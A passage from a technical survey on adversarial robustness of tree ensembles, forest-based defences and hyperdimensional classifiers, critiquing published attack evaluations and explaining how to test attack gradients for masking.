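where s sets the width of the transition. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, and the tree's output is the average of the leaf values weighted by these products. At any split, let r be the probability of reaching it, and let F₊ and F₋ be the softened outputs of the subtrees above and below the threshold. That split contributes

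r · q(1 − q)/s · (F₊ − F₋)

to the derivative with respect to xⱼ. The full derivative adds this up over all splits on xⱼ in all the trees.

A tree might output −1, the wrong class, when x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ > 0.3, and +1 otherwise. At x = (0.45, 0.2), the attacker has to change both features, because changing either one alone leaves the output at +1. Estimating the gradient one feature at a time therefore gives zero however large the step.

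With s = 0.1, the two probabilities are 0.378 and 0.269, and the softened output is 1 − 2 × 0.378 × 0.269 = 0.80. Its gradient is (−1.26, −1.48). Both signs are right, and one sign step of 0.11 changes the real prediction. With s = 0.001, the product of the two probabilities is about 10⁻⁶⁵, which rounds to zero in single precision. Each further split on the path multiplies in another probability, so as s shrinks, deep trees lose their gradients sooner than shallow ones.

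Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, built an attack from this softening. They set s to a temperature times the feature's standard deviation, since the inputs to tree models often have very different scales. (One of their printed formulas mistakenly multiplies both branch probabilities by the same subtree, and another mistakenly omits the sum over splits from the full gradient.) Because the softened surface still has nearly flat steps, they add noise to one feature at each iteration. The noise is proportional to the feature's value, so a feature equal to zero receives none.

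A softened tree sends every input down every path, which is slow. A faster version samples one path per tree according to the branch probabilities and uses only the splits on that path. The resulting gradient is correct on average.

They tested random forests of 100 trees with a maximum depth of 4, along with models from XGBoost, a widely used package for boosted trees. Their budget is in percentiles, so ε = 0.2 lets each feature move by a fifth of the training data's ranking in either direction. These are the accuracies at that budget, without the added noise:

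| Model and data | No attack | Softened trees | Gradient estimates (NES) | Genetic search (GenAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, German Credit | 71.9% | 44.8% | 45.6% | 42.9% |
| Forest, Adult Salary | 77.6% | 7.1% | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| Forest, Breast Cancer | 95.4% | 7.4% | 10.6% | 8.1% |
| XGBoost, German Credit | 75.3% | 42.3% | 41.5% | 25.4% |
| XGBoost, Adult Salary | 85.3% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
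| XGBoost, Breast Cancer | 96.0% | 7.6% | 9.1% | 7.4% |

The softened attack was over ten times as fast as NES and over a hundred times as fast as the genetic search, and usually about as effective. The exception was XGBoost on German Credit, where the genetic search succeeded on another 17% of the inputs. In a separate comparison, adding noise lowered the softened attack's result from 42.5% to 36.3%, still well above 25.4%.

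A temperature of 0.1 usually worked better than 0.001, which makes the splits nearly as sharp as those in the real model. On German Credit, a temperature of 1 worked badly because inputs that fooled the softened model often did not fool the real one.

### Searching the regions directly

A tree ensemble has finitely many regions, so the smallest perturbation has an exact answer. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, find it by writing the ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers:

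1. Each threshold comparison becomes a variable that is 0 or 1. Constraints keep comparisons on the same feature consistent, so that a feature below 0.3 is also below 0.5.
2. Each leaf gets a variable. Within a tree these add up to 1, and a leaf's variable can be 1 only if all the comparisons on its path agree.
3. The leaf values, multiplied by their variables and summed, must give the wrong class.
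4. The solver minimises the size of the change, which depends only on which thresholds each feature crosses.

Finding any input that gives an ensemble a positive score is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every ensemble. The proof turns a Boolean formula into trees, one for each clause. A satisfied clause adds 1 to the score and a violated one subtracts the number of clauses, so the total is positive only if an assignment satisfies them all. The problem is often easier for practical models, and Kantchelian and colleagues solved it for models trained on a digit-recognition task. They compared boosted trees and random forests with linear classifiers, a neural network and a Gaussian support vector machine. The tree ensembles, which have no gradient, were the easiest to fool, needing the smallest changes to the input throughout.

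In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) gave up the guarantee to make the attack faster. Each input reaches one leaf in every tree, and the combination of leaves defines a box in which the output is constant. Moving each feature only as far as the box requires gives the box's closest point to the original input, so this point is easy to find. The attack starts from a misclassified input and checks the boxes it can reach by changing the leaf in a single tree. It moves to the misclassified box closest to the original input, and repeats this until no box it can reach is closer than the current one. Changing one leaf can move several features at once, which the two-feature example above requires. When they changed one feature at a time, the average Euclidean perturbation on MNIST was about twice as large, 0.229 against 0.108.

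They compared the results with exact minima and with decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) explains that these attacks work on flat models because the distance to the boundary usually varies smoothly with direction. An attacker can measure the distance in a given direction by binary search. The table gives the average infinity-norm perturbation on MNIST for ordinary boosted trees and for trees trained to be robust.

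| Method | Ordinary trees | Robust trees |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 0.014 | 0.270 |
| Search over leaf combinations | 0.029 | 0.290 |
| Cube (random search) | 0.056 | 0.296 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack (label only) | 0.117 | 0.389 |
| SignOPT (label only) | 0.195 | 0.513 |

For the ordinary trees, the exact search took 375 seconds per image and the leaf search took a quarter of a second. The exact search's perturbations averaged under four grey levels out of 255, while SignOPT's were 14 times as large. Chen and colleagues had found that an earlier label-only attack was comparable to the exact search on their models, so the gap varies.

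Weak attacks also hide most of the benefit of robust training. Robust training increased the smallest adversarial perturbation about 19-fold when measured by the exact search, but only 2.6-fold when measured by SignOPT. The training method, due to Chen and colleagues, chooses each split by its worst-case quality when an attacker can push nearby training points across the threshold. In their ten-point example, the split that standard training would choose classifies 80% of the points correctly without an attack but none under attack, while another split still classifies 70% correctly under attack.

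Castiglione and colleagues did not compare softened trees with exact minima, so the average shortfall of gradient attacks on them is unknown. The label-only figures are the nearest evidence, since those attacks also follow local slopes and get stuck on the same rugged boundaries. A one-feature example shows how softening can miss the smallest perturbation. Suppose an ensemble of three one-split trees and a constant outputs −1 (the wrong class) below 0.4 and in a narrow strip from 0.52 to 0.53, and +1 elsewhere. From x = 0.5, the smallest successful change is just over 0.02. With s = 0.05, the strip's two thresholds nearly cancel in the gradient. The slope is +3.7, so the attacker moves left to a perturbation of 0.1, five times the minimum. With s = 0.01, the slope is −12 and the attacker moves right, but a step longer than the strip's width of 0.01 may jump over it.

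The evaluator should therefore solve the model exactly when it is small enough, and use the leaf search when it is larger. Softened trees are more useful when a forest is only one part of a longer pipeline.

### Forests as a defence

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest*, replaced the last layers of an image network with a random forest trained on the features from the remaining layers. They argued that, because a forest has no gradient, an attacker could neither compute nor approximate one. Clean accuracy fell by at most three points. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which had succeeded on every image against the original networks, failed on every image against the defended ones.

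A white-box success rate of 0% shows only that the attack received no gradient. In a further test, the attacker had the original network, crafted adversarial images on it, and tried them on the hybrid. Between 4% and 10% succeeded. This version of the attack was weak, however. Each image had to reach a chosen class, and the attack stopped as soon as the image crossed the network's decision boundary, with no margin to allow for the difference between the two models. Unlike BPDA, the attack also didn't run the forest while crafting the images. When the forest replaced only the last layers, success rose to 37% for one network and 57% for another.

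Their own black-box tests give a mixed picture:

- ZOO, which estimates derivatives from small changes to individual pixels, succeeded on 90% of images against the plain AlexNet network and 5% against its hybrid. A small change to one pixel often moves no feature across a threshold in the forest, so the estimated derivative is zero.
- Substitute models, which the attacker trains on the target's answers and then attacks, worked about equally well on both. With a budget of 0.1, they fooled the plain VGG-16 network on 70.3% of images and its hybrid on 69.7%.
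- Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, needed somewhat larger changes for one hybrid and about the same for another. On MNIST the hybrid needed smaller changes than the plain network (11.1 against 16.6). They allowed this attack only 100 steps.

The substitute models show that the hybrid still had adversarial examples and that attacking a smooth copy of it could find them. Kantchelian and colleagues' attack was set aside because it handles regression trees and the hybrid's forest uses classification trees. But each leaf of a classification tree stores numbers, the shares of each class, so the attack applies there too. It would search over the network's internal features, and the attacker would still need to find an image that produces them. A softened forest avoids that problem because its gradient continues back through the network to the pixels.

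HopSkipJumpAttack is another counterexample to the argument that an attacker needs a gradient. It moves a misclassified image towards the original until it reaches the boundary, then queries the model for the labels of many randomly shifted copies. Some copies are misclassified and others are not, so averaging the shifts, with a minus sign for the correctly classified copies, gives a direction to follow even if the model is flat on both sides of the boundary.

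In one experiment on MNIST, the attack targeted a random forest whose input pixels were first thresholded to 0 or 1, so the whole model consisted of steps and lookups. With the threshold at 0.1, about 96% of the adversarial images were within a Euclidean distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. That is a loose limit for this model, since a change of that size can push every black pixel over the threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, it can push only 36 black pixels over. The attack still reached a median distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, and 99% of images were within that distance after 25,000. Boundary Attack, which Ding and colleagues had used, had a median distance of 5 after 25,000 queries. This forest worked on pixels instead of deep features, so the result doesn't give a success rate for their hybrid, but it does refute the principle behind it.

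### Work from 2025 and 2026

*SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a defence for network intrusion detection systems, still uses the argument from missing gradients. It adds two kinds of boosted trees to its ensemble partly because gradient directions computed against them are "largely uninformative". This is true of the exact gradient, but none of the successful attacks described above depends on it. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026), by contrast, treats it as established that forests and boosted trees are highly vulnerable.

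Two other studies of security classifiers support the second view. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026) examines intrusion detectors for the network inside a car. In isolated cases, attacks on single trees, forests and XGBoost succeeded more than 90% of the time, especially with PGD. Trees have no gradient for PGD to follow, so the altered inputs were presumably made using another model.

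*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested forests and XGBoost against ZOO and two attacks that need no gradient, HopSkipJumpAttack and Square Attack. A forest scored 0.977 for robustness under ZOO. After retraining on examples from Square Attack, a random search, its score under ZOO fell to 0.928, which the paper attributes to a smoother surface that ZOO could partly follow. The original score was therefore high partly because ZOO could not find a direction. The same retraining raised XGBoost's scores under all three attacks, by 0.045 to 0.081.

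Nearest-neighbour classifiers have received less attention. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) followed up on Sitawarin and Wagner's attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reported that replacing a network's final layer with a distance-based rule can by itself change robustness substantially. If such a rule compares the input with class centres, its scores are smooth and need no softened vote. The scores can still mislead an attack that uses the wrong loss, as they did in the nearest-centre defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

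## The attacks on hyperdimensional classifiers and their results

Barkam and colleagues published the first gradient attacks on hyperdimensional classifiers in two 2023 papers. Earlier attacks, including Yang and Ren's genetic search, used no gradients. The shorter paper compares a hyperdimensional classifier with a neural network under three attacks. The longer one repeats those results and adds tests of encoders, dimensions, transferred attacks and defences. On MNIST, the hyperdimensional classifier kept more accuracy than the network under all three attacks, but several details of the experiments make it hard to say why.

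### The two models

The experiments use MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST (an extension of MNIST). The hyperdimensional model has the sinusoid encoder. When it mistakes a training image of class l for class m, training corrects both class hypervectors:

C_l ← C_l + η(1 − δ_l)·H
C_m ← C_m − η·δ_m·H

Here H is the encoded image, δ_l and δ_m are its similarities to the two classes, and η is the learning rate. An image that already resembles its own class therefore changes that class's hypervector very little.

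The network for comparison has three convolutional layers. In the main experiment, each model faces adversarial images crafted on that same model.

### Three attacks on cosine scores

For FGSM, Barkam and colleagues take one sign step on a cosine loss, whose sign they probably printed the wrong way round.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few pixels by a lot instead of changing every pixel slightly. To push an image towards class c, it gives each pixel i a saliency S(i) and changes the pixels with the highest values:

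S(i) = −(∂f_c/∂xᵢ) · Σ_{k≠c} ∂f_k/∂xᵢ

A pixel's saliency is zero if raising the pixel would lower f_c or raise the other classes' total. For the hyperdimensional model, f_c is the softmax probability computed from the ten cosines.

This choice of f makes half of the formula redundant. The ten probabilities always sum to 1, so their derivatives sum to 0, and the sum over the other classes is −∂f_c/∂xᵢ. The saliency, where it isn't zero, is the square of ∂f_c/∂xᵢ, so the attack picks the pixels that raise the chosen class's probability fastest.

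Applying softmax to unscaled cosines also weakens the attack. In the running example, the true class has a cosine of 0.50 and its nearest rival 0.40. Suppose the attacker targets that rival. Following the gradient of the rival's probability raises the rival's cosine and lowers the other nine, but only 16% of the downward push falls on the true class. If the attacker first multiplied the cosines by 20, that share would be over 99%. A trained network's scores usually differ by much more than cosines do, so the same formula probably gave a better-aimed attack on the network.

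DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It treats each difference between a rival's score and the true class's score as linear around the current image. The estimated distance to the point where rival c draws level with the true class y is then

|f_c − f_y| / ‖∇f_c − ∇f_y‖₂

The attack picks the rival with the smallest estimate and takes the step

r = |f_c − f_y| / ‖w‖₂² · w, where w = ∇f_c − ∇f_y

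It then recomputes everything at the new image and repeats until the label changes. This amounts to following the margin loss with a calculated step length. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes neither the direction nor the length of the step, so the scale of raw cosines doesn't affect this attack.

The two-input model from the section on encoding matrices gives an example. The margin there was 0.236 and its gradient was (0.404, −1.098), which has length 1.17. The first step is therefore 0.236/1.17 ≈ 0.20 long and ends just short of the boundary. The second step lands almost exactly on the boundary, about 0.23 from the original input, while the nearest boundary point is 0.21 from that input. Implementations usually lengthen the final change by a percent or two to make sure that the changed input crosses the boundary.

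The formulas printed in the longer paper use the rival class's score and gradient at the current image, but the true class's score and gradient at the original image. The linear approximation requires all of them at the current image. If the code followed the printed formulas, every step after the first would have been slightly wrong.

### What the MNIST figures can mean

The table gives the main results on MNIST, in percentage points. For attacks on the hyperdimensional model, the last column compares images crafted on that model with images crafted on the network.

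| Attack | Hyperdimensional model's lead over the network | Extra success of images crafted on the hyperdimensional model |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.15 | 5.8 |
| DeepFool | 57.16 | 12.5 |
| Saliency map | 20.19 | 4.1 |

Barkam and colleagues report an average lead of 19.9%. The lead averages 29.5 points across the three attacks on MNIST, so if the overall figure weights all nine pairs of attack and image set equally, the lead on the other two sets averages about 15 points.

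The largest lead is the hardest to interpret. DeepFool normally continues until the label changes and measures how much the image had to change, which is more for a robust model. Given enough steps, it should leave almost no image correctly classified on any model. A lead of 57.16 points means that the hyperdimensional model kept at least 57.16% accuracy, so DeepFool failed on more than half of the images. The papers give no limit on the number of steps or the size of the change, so the figure is not a robust accuracy at any stated budget.

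Later work by several of the same researchers suggests one way DeepFool could fail on such a model. In *Lipschitz-based robustness estimation for hyperdimensional learning*, Yeung, Barkam and colleagues (2025) estimate the distance to the decision boundary by dividing the score difference by the length of its gradient, the same formula that gives the length of DeepFool's first step. They warn that this estimate can be far too large for inputs close to training examples, where the gradient is nearly zero, and they show this on small synthetic datasets.

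A one-dimensional case shows how large the error can be. If a Gaussian kernel has length scale 1, and the true class's only example is at 0 and the rival's is at 3, the boundary is at 1.5. For an input at 0.1, the score difference is 0.98 and its slope is 0.143, so DeepFool steps 6.9 units when 1.4 would reach the boundary. For an input exactly at 0, the step is about 30 units. On images, clipping to the legal pixel range would shorten such a step and change its direction, and any cap on the size of the change would make the attack fail. I don't think the published details are enough to tell whether this happened.

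The papers also omit the budget behind the saliency-map figure. They state neither how many pixels the attack may change nor by how much.

### Is 0.01 equivalent to 0.03?

The shorter paper says the FGSM comparison uses "the same perturbation magnitude". The longer paper says that images crafted on the hyperdimensional model with ε = 0.01 have a perturbation equivalent to those crafted on the network with ε = 0.03, and the experiments use these two values "for fairness". It explains that the periodic activation, the high dimension and the holographic encoding make the noise more noticeable.

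The encoder can't have that effect on FGSM, which changes every pixel with a nonzero derivative by exactly ε before any clipping, however large the derivative is. For the two perturbations to have the same Euclidean length, the network's would have to change only a ninth as many pixels as the other, or about 87 if the other changes all 784. A convolutional network's gradient can be exactly zero at some pixels, but here it would have to be zero at about 700, which is a lot.

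Preprocessing may explain why the budgets differ. PyTorch code for MNIST often standardises the pixels by dividing by their standard deviation, about 0.31. If the network received standardised pixels and the hyperdimensional model raw ones, the network's step of 0.03 would be a change of 0.009 in raw pixels, almost the same as the hyperdimensional model's 0.01, and the comparison would be fair. Barkam and colleagues used PyTorch but don't mention standardising the images. If they didn't, the network was attacked with three times the budget, and the hyperdimensional model's lead of 11.15 points could shrink or reverse at equal budgets.

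### The periodic activation

Barkam and colleagues compared three encoders of the same dimension under FGSM, with ε from 0 to 0.1. At ε = 0.1, the sinusoid encoder was 21.34 points more accurate than a random projection without an activation function and 24.24 points more accurate than a binary random projection.

They attribute the sinusoid model's robustness to its periodic activation, but the comparison favours the sinusoid encoder. FGSM should be close to the strongest possible attack on a linear encoder, but it can overshoot on a periodic one. The experiment may therefore compare a figure close to the linear model's true robust accuracy with a much looser upper bound for the sinusoid model. They note on their chart that the gap is larger at higher ε, which could result from either real robustness or overshooting.

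The binary projection's exact gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a plain FGSM attack would not have reduced its accuracy. Yet the binary projection lost the most accuracy. The attack must have used either a surrogate derivative or images crafted on another model, and the paper doesn't say which.

The hyperdimensional model was more sensitive to DeepFool than to the other two attacks. Barkam and colleagues attribute this to DeepFool's "non-gradient-based sample generation", but elsewhere in the same paper they list it among the gradient-based attacks, and the formulas they print for it contain two gradients. The most effective attack therefore followed gradients, recomputed them after each step, and compared the true class directly with a rival class. This is what one would expect if FGSM failed because of its single step or its loss. DeepFool could also have been more effective because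 it made larger changes to the inputs, but nobody reported their size.

PGD would have been a more direct test, but Barkam and colleagues do not report accuracy under it. They acknowledge that their attacks reuse methods from neural networks, and they planned an attack designed for hyperdimensional mathematics.

### Evidence that the attacks worked

Under all three attacks, images crafted on the hyperdimensional model fooled it more often than images crafted on the network did, which suggests that the gradients were informative. An attack with a reversed sign or a meaningless gradient would probably not have done this. The true difference may be larger for FGSM, because the network's images may have been made with the larger ε.

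Still, 4 to 12.5 points is a small lead for an attacker who knows every parameter over one who doesn't. The introduction to the longer paper says that the network's images succeeded less than 5% of the time, but the results section reports only the differences in the table. If the 5% is right for each attack, the model's own images succeeded less than 11% of the time with FGSM, 18% with DeepFool and 10% with the saliency map, which would be very weak for white-box attacks. The 5% may instead be a loose summary of the differences, though the DeepFool difference is well above 5 points.

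Accuracy under FGSM also rose as the dimension increased from 500 to 4,500, for every value of ε. The paper reports gains of 2.56% and "up to 30.77%" but doesn't make clear which settings these figures apply to. It describes dimension as especially important against large perturbations.

There is good reason to expect some gain of this kind. With a random encoder, a similarity score is in effect an average over D random coordinates, so it differs from the underlying kernel by an error of order 1/√D. The error's gradient shrinks at the same rate. Going from 500 coordinates to 4,500 cuts both to a third, which leaves the attacker fewer accidental slopes to exploit. Yadav and colleagues' Gaussian random-feature classifiers, which are closely related to this model, showed the same trend without signs of masking. The trend in the 2023 figures is therefore easier to trust than the comparison with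 the network.

### Filtering and retraining

Barkam and colleagues tried two defences. One replaces each patch of pixels with its average before encoding. Under FGSM, this raised accuracy by 10.4 points on MNIST, 6.3 on Fashion-MNIST and 12.9 on EMNIST.

Their attack images come from the hyperdimensional model, apparently without the filter. Including the filter would make the attack no harder for an attacker who knows about it, because averaging is linear. If A is the averaging matrix and B is the encoding matrix, the encoder computes B(Ax) = (BA)x for an image x. The filtered model is therefore another hyperdimensional classifier, with encoding matrix BA, and the attacker can compute its gradient in the usual way.

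The filter helps against the old images because averaging partly cancels their changes. If the four pixels in a patch change by ±ε with unrelated signs, their average typically changes by about ε/2. The filtered model's gradient has the same sign at all four pixels, so an attack that uses it moves the average by the full ε. The filter may still help somewhat, since the attacker can no longer use fine patterns within a patch, but the published gains don't measure this.

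The other defence retrains the model on PGD images. It generally helped less than the filter and didn't help at all against the saliency map attack. That is unsurprising if the retraining images had small changes spread over every pixel, since the saliency map attack makes large changes to a few. The longer paper describes PGD as finding the smallest perturbation, which is what DeepFool tries to do. The paper doesn't give the budget or number of steps used to generate the PGD images for retraining.

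### Multi-step attacks on related models

A limited search for white-box evaluations from 2024 to 2026 found none that runs a strong multi-step attack on the inputs of a conventional hyperdimensional classifier, though one may exist. In 2025, Yeung and colleagues still described a "notable gap" in research on how these models respond to changed inputs.

The strongest multi-step test, from 2023, attacked low-dimensional computing classifiers, which keep the binary vectors of hyperdimensional computing but learn them by back-propagation, allowing much shorter vectors. Yang, Duan and colleagues, in *Achieving Certified Robustness for Brain-Inspired Low-Dimensional Computing Classifiers*, used four binary entries for each pixel value and 64 for the whole image. Their ordinary model classified about 93% of MNIST digits correctly. PGD with up to 200 iterations and an infinity-norm budget of 0.02,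 about five grey levels, fooled it on every digit it had classified correctly. The result on Fashion-MNIST was the same.

So binary vectors and similarity scores alone don't protect a model from attack. This result doesn't apply directly to a classifier with 10,000 random coordinates, because the training and the dimension differ. The figures on dimension suggest that short vectors are easier to attack.

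The same study also trained models with interval bound propagation, which can guarantee robustness without using a gradient to search for attacks. The method computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the model, given that each pixel may change by up to ε. A linear layer W turns an interval with midpoint μ and half-width r into one with midpoint Wμ and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a sign function, the new limits are the signs of the old ones. If the lower limit of the true class's score exceeds the upper limit of every other class's score, no attack within the budget can succeed. Training on a mixture of the ordinary loss and a worst-case loss computed from these limits brought PGD's success rate below 0.1%, but somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The limits independently confirmed much of this robustness, for which PGD's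 failure alone would be weak evidence.

Interval bounds are of little use for a random encoder that wasn't trained for them. With standard normal rows and 784 pixels, ε = 0.01 gives each projection an interval with a half-width of about 6.3. An MNIST digit's projections have a standard deviation of about 9, so according to the bounds, roughly half of the signs could flip. No single perturbation could flip them all, but the bounds don't reflect this because they are computed separately for each coordinate.

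In *Adversarial-HD*, Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2023) attacked a conventional hyperdimensional classifier whose encoder is sign(Px), where the entries of P are +1 or −1. The classifier sorted industrial network traffic into normal activity and 18 kinds of intrusion. They ran FGSM, PGD and three related gradient attacks on a separate convolutional network, then tested the hyperdimensional model on the altered inputs. They also tested it on inputs with four kinds of simple noise. The gradient attacks are transfer attacks, and no gradient passes through the hyperdimensional encoder.

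Their method starts with the two attacks whose outputs differ most, adds others as long as the classifier's performance keeps falling, and picks the best attack for each input. This improved the success rate by up to 36% over the best single attack. When several attacks fool the model on the same input, they choose the one whose hypervector is furthest from the class hypervector, but this can't raise the success rate because each of those attacks already succeeds. The gain comes from counting an input as broken if any attack breaks it, so single transferred attacks evidently miss many vulnerable inputs.

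### Bounds and random noise

Yeung and colleagues approached the question from the other side by looking for a distance within which no change can alter the label. For two classes, they write the score difference as

r(x) = ⟨φ(C₁) − φ(C₂), φ(x)⟩

where φ is the encoder and φ(C₁) and φ(C₂) are the class hypervectors. If r can't change faster than L per unit of distance, the label is safe within |r(x)|/L. Their abstract calls this an upper bound on the noise a model can tolerate, but it is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, which makes it a useful complement to an attack.

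They give two ways to find L. One is to search for the steepest gradient of r anywhere, but this may find only a local maximum, and then the guarantee fails. The other is to multiply the distance between the class hypervectors by the encoder's maximum rate of change. For their encoder, which stores a cosine and a sine of each projection, that rate is the largest singular value of the encoding matrix, which is easy to compute.

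In one example of the second method, the encoder uses 10,000 projections of a 784-pixel image, and the matrix entries have a standard deviation of 0.2 (a length scale of 5). The largest singular value is then about 26. If the encoded image has a cosine of 0.1 with the difference between the class hypervectors, the safe Euclidean distance is about 0.39. An attack that changes each pixel by less than 0.014 therefore cannot succeed, however it chooses the direction of the change.

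They tuned the spread of the matrix entries to increase the average estimated distance on MNIST 1s and 2s. Test accuracy rose and then fell as the estimate increased. They tested the resulting models by adding random noise but didn't attack them.

Random noise alone can show that a model is fragile. Kusari (2026), in *Encoding Robust Topological Signatures for Hyperdimensional Computing*, tested a basic pixel-based classifier on MNIST, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 9.78% when Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added to the images. Nearly all such noise stays within ±0.4 at every pixel, so robust accuracy against perturbations of up to that size could hardly be above 10%. The inherent noise tolerance often attributed to hyperdimensional classifiers usually refers to errors in the stored hypervectors, which is a different property from tolerance of noisy images.

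These figures may be unreliable, though. The accuracy of a convolutional network in the same experiment fell from 99.1% to 11.35%, a surprisingly large drop for noise of this size. Exactly 11.35% of the MNIST test images are 1s, so the network may have labelled every image "1". An error in scaling the noisy images could cause that, and it could have affected the hyperdimensional model too.

Kusari's own encoder adds descriptions of a digit's outline and holes, and kept 88.79% accuracy under the same noise. Extracting holes involves thresholding the image and finding connected regions. Both steps block gradients, so a white-box attack would need differentiable substitutes for them. Random noise is unlikely to fill the loop of a 6 or join the open ends of a 3, but an attacker who knows that the model counts holes would try to make such changes.

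## Checking whether the gradients mislead

If a model stays accurate under attack, either no change within the budget fools it or the attack failed to find one that does. An evaluator can't distinguish these cases from the accuracy alone, so they have to test the attack as well as the model. Many published defences looked strong only because nobody had tested the attacks used against them.

### Obfuscated gradients in published defences

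Gradient masking can be deliberate or accidental, as *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) notes. Athalye and colleagues use a narrower term, "obfuscated gradients", for masking that follows from the design of a defence. It excludes networks that learn misleading gradients during training. They group obfuscated gradients by cause:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because the model contains steps or is numerically unstable. The group also includes smooth operations whose gradient does not lead to a high loss overall.
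- Stochastic gradients come from models that make random choices at test time, so each gradient is correct for only one draw.
- Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, where the product of many slopes becomes too small or too large to use.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly, while staying within the limits on the attacker that each defence's designers had set.

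PixelDefend cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it. Its designers claimed 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and considered it impractical to attack through the cleaning stage. BPDA, which approximates the gradient of that stage, reduced accuracy to 9%. Another defence switches off neurons at random, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. A longer attack that averaged ten gradients at every step reduced its accuracy to 0%. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both trained on adversarial examples.

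Undefended models can mask their gradients too. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Three undefended convolutional networks kept some accuracy even when the attacker could change the image without limit, because numerical instability had turned their gradients into zeros. A two-class version of the DLR loss overcame the problem. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues knew of no earlier case of masking without a defence, but Biggio and colleagues had found near-zero gradients in undefended networks in 2013.

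### Four faults that look like robustness

The three causes are all properties of the model, but the attack code can also contain errors. Sorting the faults by how to repair them is more useful to an evaluator.

| Fault | Symptom | Deciding test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code computes a wrong derivative | The attack does no better than random changes, or increases the margin | Measured slopes disagree with the computed gradient | Correct the code |
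| The derivative is correct but zero, or lost to rounding | Inputs come back unchanged | Count exact zeros, then repeat in double precision | Use the margin loss or rescale the scores; for a true step, use a surrogate |
| The derivative is correct but informative only very close to the input | The loss rises at first, then falls or jumps about | Scan the loss along the attack direction | Take shorter steps, add restarts, or average the gradient over noise |
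| A surrogate derivative points the wrong way | The gradient is large but the real loss does not rise | Compare predicted and actual changes over steps of the attack's size | Try other surrogate widths, or estimate the gradient from outputs |

If a zero gradient becomes nonzero in double precision, rounding was the cause. If it stays zero, the model probably contains a step or lookup, or is so flat that the gradient underflows even in double precision. A randomised model has a version of the third fault, since each gradient is correct for one random draw but may be a poor guide to the average. Yang and Ren's classifier with random tie-breaking is an example.

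One fault can hide another, so the evaluator should rerun the tests after each repair. For example, as long as rounding sets the gradient to zero, an error elsewhere in the backward pass has no visible effect.

### Test the derivative first

The first test compares the computed gradient with slopes measured from the model's outputs. The evaluator picks a direction v of length 1, moves the input a short distance c each way along it, and computes

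[ L(x + c·v) − L(x − c·v) ] / 2c

This should equal g·v, where g is the gradient from the attack's code.

If c is too large, the curvature of the loss distorts the measured slope, with an error that grows as c². If c is too small, the two losses agree in nearly all their digits, and subtracting them leaves mostly rounding error, which grows as 1/c. The errors roughly balance when c is the cube root of the computer's relative precision, multiplied by the distance over which the scores change appreciably. For a periodic encoder or a Gaussian kernel, that distance is the length scale ℓ. The relative precision is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ in single precision (float32) and 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision (float64), which gives

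- c ≈ 0.005·ℓ in float32
- c ≈ 0.000006·ℓ in float64

The two-input model from the section on encoding matrices shows both errors. The derivative of its margin with respect to the first input is 0.404. With c = 0.5, the measured slope is 0.807, twice the correct value, and with c = 0.05 it is 0.407. With c = 10⁻⁶ in single precision, the two margins differ by only about 54 times the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers, so a few rounding errors can change the measured slope by several percent.

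This test works better in double precision, even if the attack itself will run in single precision. The two slopes should then agree to at least five or six digits, unless the input is close to a kink. In single precision, sums over 10,000 coordinates accumulate rounding errors, so a mismatch of about 1% is acceptable.

The choice of direction also matters. The slope along the computed gradient is large and easy to measure, but a test along this direction alone can miss a serious error. Suppose a bug sets the gradient to zero at half of the pixels and leaves it correct at the rest. The measured slope along this truncated gradient equals its length, so the test passes. Testing a few random directions and a few single pixels would reveal the error.

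The test can also pass because the measured slope and the computed gradient are both zero, which happens when a saturated softmax flattens the loss. The evaluator should therefore check that both are nonzero before comparing them.

For an encoder with a sign function, the measured slope is zero at any tiny c, whatever gradient the surrogate gives. The evaluator can still test the surrounding code by replacing the sign function with tanh in both the forward and backward passes, because the relaxed model has a true gradient. To test the surrogate itself, the evaluator restores the sign function and uses steps of the same size as the attack's, as with a fitted stand-in.

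*DRIFT* (2025), which presents a defence for image classifiers, applies this test along ten random directions for each image, with c at 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The mismatches were mostly between 0.001 and 0.01, and the paper concludes that the gradients are informative and not masked. However, the mismatches should be stated as fractions of the slope, which can be just as small. The median gradient had a length of 1.67, which for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels means a typical slope of only 0.004 along a random direction.

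Even perfect agreement shows only that the derivative is correct close to the input. The loss sin t + 0.01·sin(1000t), the earlier example for Laplacian random features, has a slope of 11 at t = 0. The measured slope is 10.98 with c = 0.0001, so the code passes, but it is 0.46 with c = 0.01, a plausible attack step. The evaluator therefore needs two values of c, a tiny one to check the code and one the size of the attack's steps to check whether the gradient is useful at that distance.

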